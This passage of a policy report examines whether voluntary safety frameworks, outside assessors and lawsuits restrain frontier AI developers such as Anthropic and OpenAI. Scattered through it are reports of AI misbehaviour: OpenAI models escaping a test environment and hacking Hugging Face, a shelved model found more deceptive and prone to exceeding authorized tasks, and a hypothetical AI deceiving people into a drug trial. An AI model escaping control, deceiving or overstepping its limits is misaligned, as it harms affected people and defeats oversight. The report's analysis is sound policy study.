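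Tempe's ordinance applies to city agencies, so it does not appear to cover Arizona State University, which had a Flock camera on its Tempe campus in August. It also does not stop the city from buying other cameras. A month before the ban, Tempe approved a five-year deal with Axon that includes new cameras for patrol cars (Adams, 2026, *Tempe approves multi-million dollar deal to consolidate police technology agreements*). The city is buying them without plate reading, but Axon offers it on that model, so the ban now has to stop the police from adding the feature to cameras they already own.

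## Do voluntary limits bind frontier AI developers?

Voluntary limits have delayed several frontier models by weeks, and in early 2026 Anthropic put a $200 million Pentagon contract at risk to keep two of its limits. But each developer writes its own rules, judges whether it has followed them, and can change them when they become expensive. Anthropic made the most important change in February 2026, when it withdrew a promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind.

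### How a safety framework works

The version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 had four steps:

1. **Capability threshold.** Anthropic listed abilities that would make a model much more dangerous. One was the ability to significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make and use a biological or chemical weapon.
2. **Evaluation.** Anthropic tested a model fully if it was notably more capable than the last one tested, or after six months of improvements. If the company could not show that the model was well below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it.
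3. **Required safeguard.** Crossing the weapons threshold triggered a set of protections called ASL-3. These included measures against misuse and enough security to stop criminal hackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that training produces.
4. **Decision.** The chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" decided whether the safeguards were good enough. They then told the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that Anthropic consults on policy changes.

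The chief executive and the officer could also approve temporary substitutes for a safeguard, if these gave the same protection. The board could rewrite the policy after consulting the trust. Neither step required a regulator's approval.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. Models that reach "High" need safeguards before release, and those that reach "Critical" also need them during development. The Decoder reported that an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, but management makes the final decision. A critic complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI never stated how confident it had to be in its safeguards.

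### Promises from 2023 and 2024

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI labs to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading developer announced a pause. Because the companies had not promised one, their response is evidence about the effect of outside pressure, not about whether developers keep their commitments.

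In July 2023, seven companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test models before release, protect model weights and report their models' limits, among other things. Nine more companies joined later. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored all 16 on their public disclosures in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average score was 53%, and OpenAI scored highest with 83%. The average for protecting weights was only 17%, though companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security.

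At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. Most of the leading American developers published frameworks. But by GovAI's count, only 12 companies, including Anthropic, had one in early 2026, so at least four of the original 16 had not kept their promise to publish one.

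The harder promise, to stop at a threshold, is difficult to check because each company chose its own thresholds. A company can continue without breaking the promise by deciding that a model falls just short of a threshold or by moving the threshold.

### Anthropic withdraws its promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer) if its safety work could not keep up. Under the more specific May 2025 version, if a model in training became as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security, Anthropic would stop training until it had that security.

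Anthropic did put ASL-3 into effect that month without being sure that its models had crossed the threshold, which is how a cautious framework should work. Anthropic says the policy led it to develop better software for blocking dangerous requests and answers.

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the general promise to pause. Anthropic now keeps two lists, one of safeguards it plans to adopt whatever its rivals do and a more demanding one that it recommends to the whole industry. It wrote of the second list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Its remaining promises to delay depend on what competitors are doing and apply only to models that cross its threshold for automating AI research, which it calls "highly capable".

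| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has a clear lead | Delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk |
| All competitors at this level have strong safeguards | Delay until its own are at least as good |
| A close competitor has weak safeguards | No promise to delay, though it would "strongly consider" a pause |

The last row describes the kind of race in which pausing hurts a developer most and is perhaps most needed. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. It also pointed to practical limits, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies.

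GovAI thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep a commitment it would not follow, but worried that other developers might use the change as an excuse. Both points seem right. A promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives outsiders false confidence. But the new wording makes it much less embarrassing to carry on without safeguards than the old wording did.

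### Clauses about careless rivals

Even before the revision, a footnote in Anthropic's May 2025 policy allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without similar protections. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate.

OpenAI added a similar clause in April 2025. If a rival releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards", OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It set four conditions:

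- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

The clause was one of the parts of the new framework that drew criticism, according to Fortune (2025).

The reasoning behind both clauses is that a second unsafe model adds little to the danger from the first. This can be true for each company and still lead to a bad result. Suppose one careless release creates a 10% chance of disaster, and each further careless release adds one percentage point. Five other developers could each call their contribution small, but together they would raise the risk to 15%.

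Of OpenAI's four conditions, public acknowledgment is the most useful because outsiders can see whether the company has met it, while OpenAI itself judges whether it has met the other three.

### OpenAI delays training and shelves a model

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is the best evidence that a framework can slow a developer down. On August 7, OpenAI told Axios that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in Astra, a model it was still developing. It expanded its safety tests and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Its framework requires roughly this at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) called the delay possibly the first public case of a leading lab slowing a model specifically because of cyber risks.

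OpenAI was also responding to an embarrassing incident in which its models escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, then continued with smaller runs under tighter controls. It held back some larger runs for longer and restarted the biggest on August 28. OpenAI later introduced an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend and can block even internal use (OpenAI).

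Anthropic was not pausing. Days before OpenAI described its pause, Anthropic had insisted that its safety measures were good enough to continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down anyway, although both companies were preparing to go public.

On September 28, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within authorized tasks.

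OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November, so customers got an upgrade perhaps two to seven weeks later than planned. In such a competitive market, that delay was a real but small setback. OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and decided when a successor was ready, so outsiders could not easily tell whether it had fixed the problem or accepted more risk.

### Anthropic reaches its threshold for automated research

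Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research. One way to meet it is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" that capabilities are improving at twice the normal rate, plausibly because AI is doing much of the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold gain. Twice that rate means two years' progress in one, or an 81-fold gain (9 × 9).

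On November 2, as it prepared to go public, Anthropic warned investors in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. The next amendment, on November 10, stated that Anthropic had met it. The company based this on what it expected from future models, not on what current ones could do. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages.

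The policy did not require a pause. Instead, Anthropic's plan for this threshold calls for:

- research into unusually strong security;
- detailed records of all critical AI development, with AI checking them for suspicious behavior by people or models;
- systematic tests of its models' alignment;
- internal testers who find more ways around its safeguards than outside bounty hunters do;
- published risk reports with outside review.

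Anthropic set a public, nonbinding goal for internal testers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met the goal in October, almost three months early. So a nonbinding goal can lead a developer to act, though Anthropic itself judged whether it had met this one.

The May 2025 policy was much stricter about a similar threshold, "dramatic acceleration" in the growth of AI capabilities. It required, at a minimum, security that could protect the weights from state-level hackers. The current policy only recommends such security to the industry, and Anthropic promises only research toward it, so the 2026 revision made a practical difference within nine months.

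Soon afterward, on November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining for its next frontier model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had prompted the decision and that its purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). More than 100 technical employees moved from advancing the models to safety projects (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*).

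Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones, according to Gangwar (2026), in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, described the wait as an experiment. He quoted Amodei as saying the company had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its software for detecting misuse was not good enough.

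These steps went further than the policy required. They also contradict a prediction from October, when Mowshowitz (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026) took the company's plans to mean that it would accept embedded evaluators but not slow down on its own.

Six weeks is still a short delay for a company moving this fast. At double the normal rate, a company would make 104 weeks' worth of ordinary progress in a year, or 92 if all progress stopped for six weeks. Anthropic's progress will not stop completely, because the delay covers only the pretraining of one model.

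### A rival takes the Pentagon's work

The nearest parallel to refusing to sell facial recognition to police is Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the department use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use it for "all lawful purposes". Its spokesman denied any interest in mass surveillance or in weapons that operate without human involvement, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. The two sides were therefore arguing over who should set the limits as well as what they should be.

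Anthropic had much more to lose than Microsoft, which had refused police departments that were not its customers. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon was worth $200 million (Fortune, 2026). After Amodei refused the terms in late February, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth added that no military contractor or supplier could do business with the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic vs. White House puts $60 billion at risk* (2026). On March 4 the Pentagon formally labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which Rosen, in *Expert Comment*, called unprecedented for an American company.

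Anthropic's rival OpenAI took the work, signing its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Trump's and Hegseth's announcements. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) describes how the Pentagon had been preparing for this by pressing OpenAI, Google and xAI to accept the terms that Anthropic was resisting.

It is less clear whether OpenAI also agreed to the uses Anthropic had refused. It announced three limits, which ruled out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores (The Hacker News' *Pentagon Designates Anthropic* (2026)). OpenAI also said it would control the safety systems and involve its own security-cleared staff (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*).

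OpenAI's deal did not explicitly bar the Pentagon from collecting Americans' publicly available information, according to Axios' *OpenAI-Pentagon deal faces same safety concerns that plagued Anthropic talks* (2026). Anthropic considered such a ban essential, because software can combine public records into a detailed picture of someone's life. OpenAI later began revising the contract to clarify its limits on domestic surveillance and on use by intelligence agencies, AiNews reported.

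After Anthropic refused, the contract moved almost at once to OpenAI, as critics of the face recognition pauses would have predicted. The limits partly survived, because OpenAI publicly adopted similar ones. Anthropic's refusal may have made it harder for OpenAI to sign without any limits. Amazon's pause achieved less, since Clearview never copied Amazon's restrictions.

### Two differences from face recognition

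A face recognition vendor that stops selling to police no longer helps them, but a frontier AI developer that delays a release can still use the model internally to write software, run experiments or train the next model. Customers notice the delay, but the company's AI development may continue at the same pace.

A pause on release reduces some dangers, such as a customer using the model to attack a company's network. It does little about a model that misbehaves inside the developer's systems, or about AI research speeding up until no one can supervise it. A pause can apply to training, internal use or release, and outsiders need to know which one a company means.

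Developers have begun to limit internal use as well. OpenAI's August pause covered internal work, and Amodei says Anthropic delayed the full internal use of one model while it improved its monitoring. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers unreleased models and describes a review before internal deployment. However, if an internal model poses significantly greater risks than earlier ones, Anthropic's policy gives the company 30 days after reaching that conclusion to publish an analysis, and the model could be doing research during that time.

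The second difference is that few companies can replace a frontier developer, which should make each pause more effective and an agreement easier to reach. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within about nine hours on September 12, 2026.

But the Pentagon needed only one willing substitute and found it the same day. Having few suppliers helps only if all of them hold back. Huamani and Chan (2026) noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that the leading labs could slow down whenever they liked, but that their proposals depended on one another's cooperation and, to some extent, on regulation. Foreign competitors make agreement even harder. Amodei rejects a complete halt partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

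### The five tests applied

The tests drawn from the face recognition pauses give mixed results for four recent cases.

| Test | OpenAI's summer training pause | Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | Anthropic's pretraining delay | Anthropic's refusal of Pentagon terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Some frontier training | Release of one model | Pretraining of one model | Two uses of Claude |
| End condition | Security rules set by OpenAI | OpenAI's own alignment standards | January, or later if Anthropic is not satisfied | None announced |
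| Revenue at stake | Indirect, through later launches | Sales of an upgrade | Indirect; current models stay on sale | $200 million contract and other federal business |
| Substitutes | Rivals kept training | Older OpenAI models and rivals' models | Current Claude models and rivals' models | OpenAI signed within hours |
| Outside verification | Little at the time | OpenAI's own tests | METR has staff inside the company | The customer complained publicly |

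Anthropic's refusal cost the most. It was also the easiest to verify, because a customer that is refused has a strong incentive to say so. Outsiders might not notice if a company quietly restarted a training run, so limits on training need inspectors much more than limits on sales do.

The end conditions are the weakest part of these voluntary limits. Microsoft's police pledge at least depended on a national law, which the company could not pass itself. In the three AI cases with an end condition, the developer decides whether it has met the condition.

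### What outside assessors can see

Outside checks on frontier developers have improved in 2026. The nonprofit METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was given access to unpublished material and has reviewed two parts of Anthropic's August risk report.

In October, METR reviewed an Anthropic report claiming that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against people's intentions. METR's best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Anthropic had withheld some evidence from the public version, and that evidence made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than it appeared.

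In November, METR examined the threshold for automated research. Anthropic had reported that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. According to Zinner, METR calculated that figures in the private version implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold by July 15. Most of the researchers involved, at both organizations, leaned toward thinking the models had not.

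Anthropic had revised the definition of this threshold on July 8, a week before that date, to clarify that AI's contribution would not count as "dramatic acceleration" if overall progress was steady or slowing. Anthropic said the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize", which is believable, and it did declare the threshold met four months later. But when a measurement is this close to a threshold, whoever defines the threshold can easily determine whether it has been met.

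Redactions limit what the public can learn from these reviews. Anthropic could remove any nonpublic information from METR's November review, though METR could disclose any removals and whether its findings depended on the missing material. In a broader assessment published the same day, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including forecasts for future models, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

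That concern is reasonable, since publishing a recipe for faster AI research would defeat the purpose of the review. But it means the public has to trust METR's reading of evidence it cannot examine.

Both companies now have assessors working inside them. Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees would have "employee-like access", and compared them to the examiners that regulators station in banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Johnson reports that Anthropic has also brought in SecureBio and Accenture.

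In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organization works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

The comparison with bank examiners overstates these assessors' power. Examiners can legally order a bank to change its practices, while these assessors work at the companies' invitation. They can report that a company has broken its own rules but, like Axon's ethics board, they can't stop it. Even so, they have far more access than anybody had to Amazon's records of which police forces used Rekognition.

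### Do reputation, staff and customers make up the difference?

Defenders of voluntary limits can argue that a company has reasons to keep them even without a law, because if it breaks its promise, researchers can quit, customers can leave, and rivals can point it out. California and New York have also begun to turn parts of companies' voluntary frameworks into legal duties.

Staff probably have the most influence, because frontier developers compete hard for a small number of researchers. Fortune reported that when the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, many OpenAI employees signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's position. A total of 1,171 employees of frontier companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist and an Anthropic co-founder, signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. In September, an Anthropic researcher resigned and publicly warned about the dangers of AI, and within days the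 heads of the leading labs were calling for a slowdown.

The July statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow automated AI research. The signatories wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. They asked for help because they doubted voluntary limits would be enough.

Customers also rewarded Anthropic during the dispute, sending Claude to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps. AiNews reported a 295% surge in people uninstalling ChatGPT, but that figure means little without the usual number of uninstalls. OpenAI's decision to revise its contract is stronger evidence that the criticism had an effect.

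Investors did not punish caution either, at least at first. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news that it was delaying its next model. The rise may have had other causes, and a six-week delay to an unreleased model is not very expensive. Investors might react differently if Anthropic stopped selling Claude for six months.

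The same audiences did little when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause. AI safety researchers criticized the company, but nine months later it raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Many people will delete an app over a surveillance contract, but few will over a revised definition in a safety policy. Reputation is therefore likely to protect limits that the public can understand and see broken, and to do much less for the technical promises about training and internal use that safety frameworks mostly depend on.

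## Could private lawsuits restrain frontier AI developers?

Private lawsuits have already cost one frontier developer $1.5 billion, and they have probably led chatbot companies to treat children more carefully. They are much less effective against the catastrophic risks that safety frameworks mainly address, because plaintiffs cannot show an injury before a catastrophe happens, and the damages afterward would be more than any company could pay.

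BIPA suits worked because plaintiffs were easy to identify, a missing consent form proved the violation without evidence of loss, statutory damages added up across a class, and most defendants could pay. AI harms meet these four conditions to very different degrees.

| Condition | Misuse of personal data | Injury to a user | Catastrophe that has not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifiable plaintiff | Yes, if people can show that a developer took their data | Yes: the user or the family | Nobody in particular |
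| Violation provable without a loss | Only under a statute such as BIPA | No: the plaintiff must link the product to the injury | No |
| Damages that add up | Yes, if a statute fixes a sum | Large in each case, but hard to combine in a class action | Too large for any award to cover |
| Defendant who can pay | Usually | Depends on the company | No |

Lawsuits over data are the most similar to BIPA cases, and some are brought under BIPA itself, such as the Illinois suits over Meta's AI training. Plaintiffs are trying similar claims elsewhere. In October 2026 a proposed class action accused OpenAI of wrongly collecting children's data. It was one of five private suits against the company that week described in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Authors can seek a fixed sum under copyright law, but most Americans have no statute that pays them one when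 a developer trains a model on their data.

### Authors collect $1.5 billion from Anthropic

In 2024 the novelist Andrea Bartz and two other writers sued Anthropic for downloading books from two pirate websites, Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that training chatbots on copyrighted books was not illegal, but that Anthropic had wrongfully acquired millions of books (ABC News, *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books*, 2026). The company settled that August, before a trial on the piracy.

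Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín gave final approval to the class action settlement on July 20, 2026. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) covers 482,460 works. Copyright law allows damages of $200 to $150,000 per work, depending mostly on how blameworthy the copying was.

| Sum per work | Total for 482,460 works |
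|---|---|
| $200, the lowest possible award | $96 million |
| $750, the usual minimum | $362 million |
| About $3,100, the settlement before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, the maximum for willful copying | $72 billion |

Anthropic said it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle rather than risk more than $1 trillion at trial, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic $1.5 Billion Copyright Pact Wins Judge's Approval*. That figure matches the maximum award for the roughly seven million pirated copies in Alsup's ruling. The final list of books is much shorter because it leaves out duplicates and books without a timely copyright registration. Like White Castle's $17 billion, the $1 trillion figure was a defendant's worst-case estimate, but it helps explain why Anthropic paid so much despite a partly favorable ruling.

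The case met all four BIPA conditions. Registration records identified the owners, and the downloads proved the copying. The statute set the damages, and Anthropic could pay them, having raised $13 billion from investors in the week the parties disclosed the settlement amount. The records also helped owners get paid. Owners had claimed 91.3% of the works by April 2026, whereas about 9% of people typically file claims in consumer biometric settlements. The judge cut the lawyers' fees to about $101.56 million, or 6.8% of the fund, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026).

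#### Did Anthropic change how it trains models?

Anthropic must destroy the files it downloaded from the two sites and any copies of them, unless the law requires it to keep them. Courthouse News reports that it had 30 days from the final judgment to destroy the original files. It did not have to delete any models. Class members asked for that and for an end to training on scanned books, but the judge ruled that these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

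Anthropic also told the court that no part of either pirate collection was in the training data of any model it had released commercially. News reports, including ABC's, nonetheless describe the case as being about training Claude on pirated books. If Anthropic's statement is accurate, destroying the files took nothing away from its products.

The company had already found a legal way to get books. According to Alsup's ruling, from early 2024, before the authors sued, it bought print books in bulk, cut off their bindings and scanned them. As with Facebook's tagging and Rite Aid's cameras, the defendant had begun to change its practices before it paid.

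The settlement should still discourage piracy, because a used book often costs a few dollars, while a pirated one has now cost Anthropic about $3,100. But developers that avoid this liability by buying books can train models just as large and capable, so the suit did not restrict training itself.

Authors kept some leverage because they gave up only claims about Anthropic's past copying, up to August 25, 2025. They can still sue over what its models produce or anything the company does later. Other developers got no clear answer from the case. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the case ended without setting the precedent the rest of the industry dreads, and dozens of copyright suits against AI companies continue.

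### Is a chatbot a product?

In February 2024 Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google that October. The ABA Journal's *Generative artificial intelligence developers face lawsuits over user suicides* lists her main claims as wrongful death, product liability, negligence and unfair business practices.

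Product liability matters most for developers in general. Under Florida law, a person injured by a defective product can recover from its maker without proving carelessness. This rule covers only products, and Character.AI argued that its app was a service. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway decided that the app was a product for Garcia's claims arising from its design, but not for those arising from ideas or expressions within it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

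Under this test, a missing age check is a design choice, and a feature that stores what children reveal about themselves probably is too. In written testimony to the Senate, Garcia (2025) complained of a memory feature that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". A claim that a character expressed a harmful opinion would be harder to bring. It will often be difficult to separate a language model's design from what it expresses, because the design determines what the model is likely to write.

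The companies also argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output as speech that users had a right to receive. Conway accepted that Character.AI could assert its users' rights, but she was "not prepared" to treat the output as speech at that stage (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). The companies had relied on comparisons with video games and social media without explaining why a language model's words are expressive. She did dismiss one claim, for intentional infliction of emotional distress, Futurism reported.

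Her reasoning about Google could matter to frontier developers that sell models to other companies. Garcia had two theories:

- **Google supplied a component.** The maker of a part can be liable if it substantially helped to build the part into the final product and this made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed the underlying AI technology.
- **Google helped knowingly.** This requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Garcia pointed to internal Google research on the dangers of its own chatbot model, and to computing services that Google had tailored to Character.AI.

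Conway allowed both to proceed. She distinguished Google's tailored services from ordinary services open to everybody, so a developer that sells the same model access to every customer may have a better defense. That defense would be weaker if the developer customized the model for an app it knew to be dangerous.

The ruling has limited weight as precedent because Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true, and her decision does not bind other courts. Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product* describes it as one of the first decisions on the question. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that early wins like this might give plaintiffs false hope, or might lead to so many suits that they "extinguish the AI industry". Neither has happened. The case settled, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

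### What the injury suits achieved

Google and Character.AI agreed in principle in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families. *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the companies did not disclose the terms or admit liability. Confidential settlements may compensate families well, but other developers learn little from them about how much a dangerous design will cost. More families went on to sue, but *Character.AI & Google Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) reports that none of the cases had become a certified class action by June. That is unsurprising, because each injury has its own history, whereas one missing consent form can affect thousands of workers in the same way.

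In October 2025, before it settled the lawsuits, Character.AI announced that it would bar people under 18 from open-ended chats with its characters and introduced a new age-check system. The ban withdrew the main feature from a group of devoted users, a much bigger change than adding a warning label. The lawsuits were probably one cause, but the FTC was also investigating how chatbots affect children. The announcement does not show how many teenagers got past the age checks.

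OpenAI has fought a similar case for longer. Matthew and Maria Raine sued it in a California court in August 2025, after their 16-year-old son, Adam, died by suicide. They claim that ChatGPT acted as a "suicide coach", and their legal theories include defective design, failure to warn and negligence. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death. It said in its court response that he had misused the chatbot and that it had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. The company introduced parental controls the month after the Raines sued. Their case was still going in January 2026, when Nolan reported on the Character.AI settlement.

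Causation is the hardest thing to prove in a case like the Raines' lawsuit against OpenAI, and BIPA plaintiffs do not have to prove it. The Raines have to persuade a jury that ChatGPT's design contributed to their son's death, which may have had several causes.

The link is weaker still when a user harms somebody else. A woman has sued OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI replies that it could not have known his plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. A developer would probably make the same argument if a terrorist used its model to make a biological weapon.

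Lawsuits have nevertheless continued. In October 2026, the legal group Tech Justice Law (2026) filed three more against OpenAI, one over the death of a 15-year-old. OpenAI can afford to defend these cases and to pay if it loses, whereas Character.AI could not be sure it could afford either.

### A defendant that cannot pay

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, with more than $50 million in debt, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds" (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026).

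Lawsuits were probably not the main reason Character.AI filed for bankruptcy. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relies on 404 Media's account of the chief executive's court declaration, puts computing costs at $10 million a month in 2025. Revenue from all sources never exceeded $5.3 million a month, so the company would have been losing money even without the suits. The suits may have made it harder to find investors willing to cover the losses, as investors still do for OpenAI and Anthropic.

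Bankruptcy puts most injured users in line with other unsecured creditors, behind lenders with collateral and the lawyers who run the case. At an auction in December, Smirks and Pangs bid over $32 million for the Character.AI platform, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of the technology and for certain legal claims that belong to Character.AI. Together, the bids roughly equal the lower bound on Character.AI's debts, so there may be little left for people whose injury claims a court has yet to value.

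The platform, meanwhile, can continue operating without those claims. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, as bankruptcy law often allows. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed in November went further by requiring a court to find that the buyer has no liability for users' interactions with the service before the sale, according to Rijo (2026) in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. It also required that the court order impose no duties the buyer had not accepted. The sale still needs the court's approval.

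Dozens of state attorneys general asked for any sale to include protections for children and for users' privacy, which the families could not obtain through their claims for money. The buyer will also be liable for its own conduct. But the chatbots keep running, while liability for past harm stays with a company that has almost no future.

Clearview's victims faced a similar problem and accepted shares instead of cash. Garcia was better placed to get compensation because she had also sued Google. For people injured by a small company's app, the defendant most able to pay may be the large developer that supplied the model.

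### Weil's proposal for near misses

Even the richest developer could not pay for a catastrophe. If a company with $500 billion in assets had a model that caused $50 trillion in damage, it could pay for at most 1% of the harm, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it far too little reason to prevent such a disaster. Insurance does not solve this, because no insurer could cover a loss that large. The worst disasters might also leave no courts in which to sue.

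The law professor Gabriel Weil has the most developed answer. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he proposes that courts make developers pay for this uninsurable risk when a smaller accident reveals it. The developer would pay the victim ordinary compensation, plus punitive damages based on how much worse the accident could have been.

In one of Weil's examples, an AI system runs a trial of a risky drug. It cannot recruit enough participants honestly, so it deceives and pressures people into joining, and some fall ill. Their medical costs and suffering might be modest, but the episode suggests that the developer released a system that will harm people to reach its goal, and that a more capable version might have done far more damage.

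In its simplest form, the calculation is:

*punitive damages per accident = q × H ÷ n*

Here *q* is the probability that the developer's decision would cause an uninsurable disaster, *H* is the size of that disaster, and *n* is the number of smaller accidents expected from the same decision. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the deaths of eight billion people would cost $80 quadrillion. A one-in-a-million chance of human extinction would therefore have an expected cost of $80 billion. If 100 smaller accidents were expected, each would carry $800 million in punitive damages. The developer would then expect to pay the full $80 billion through damages for the smaller accidents, while it still existed to pay.

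Weil would impose more of the liability for accidents that resemble the feared disaster. A court can learn little from a chatbot's bad tax advice about whether the chatbot might escape human control. He would also make developers of dangerous systems strictly liable, meaning liable even if they had been careful, and require them to carry insurance.

The hack of Hugging Face by escaped OpenAI models is a better test case than the drug trial. Under ordinary rules, Hugging Face could plausibly claim the cost of its investigation and repairs, which would be a small sum for OpenAI. Weil's rules would also have the jury consider what the escape revealed about the chance of a much worse one.

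#### Objections to the proposal

The jury would have to estimate *q*, and experts disagree about it by several orders of magnitude. In the example above, changing *q* from one in a million to one in ten thousand raises the award from $800 million to $80 billion. Weil can fairly reply that the present rule also relies on an estimate, since awarding nothing treats the risk as zero. But a penalty guides a company only if the company can roughly predict the amount, as it could with BIPA's damages of $1,000 and $5,000.

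Causation would also be harder to prove. A plaintiff would have to show that the model's own misbehavior caused the accident, rather than a user's instructions or a customer's faulty software. The court would then have to accept that the same fault could lead to a catastrophe. The developer would usually hold the best evidence.

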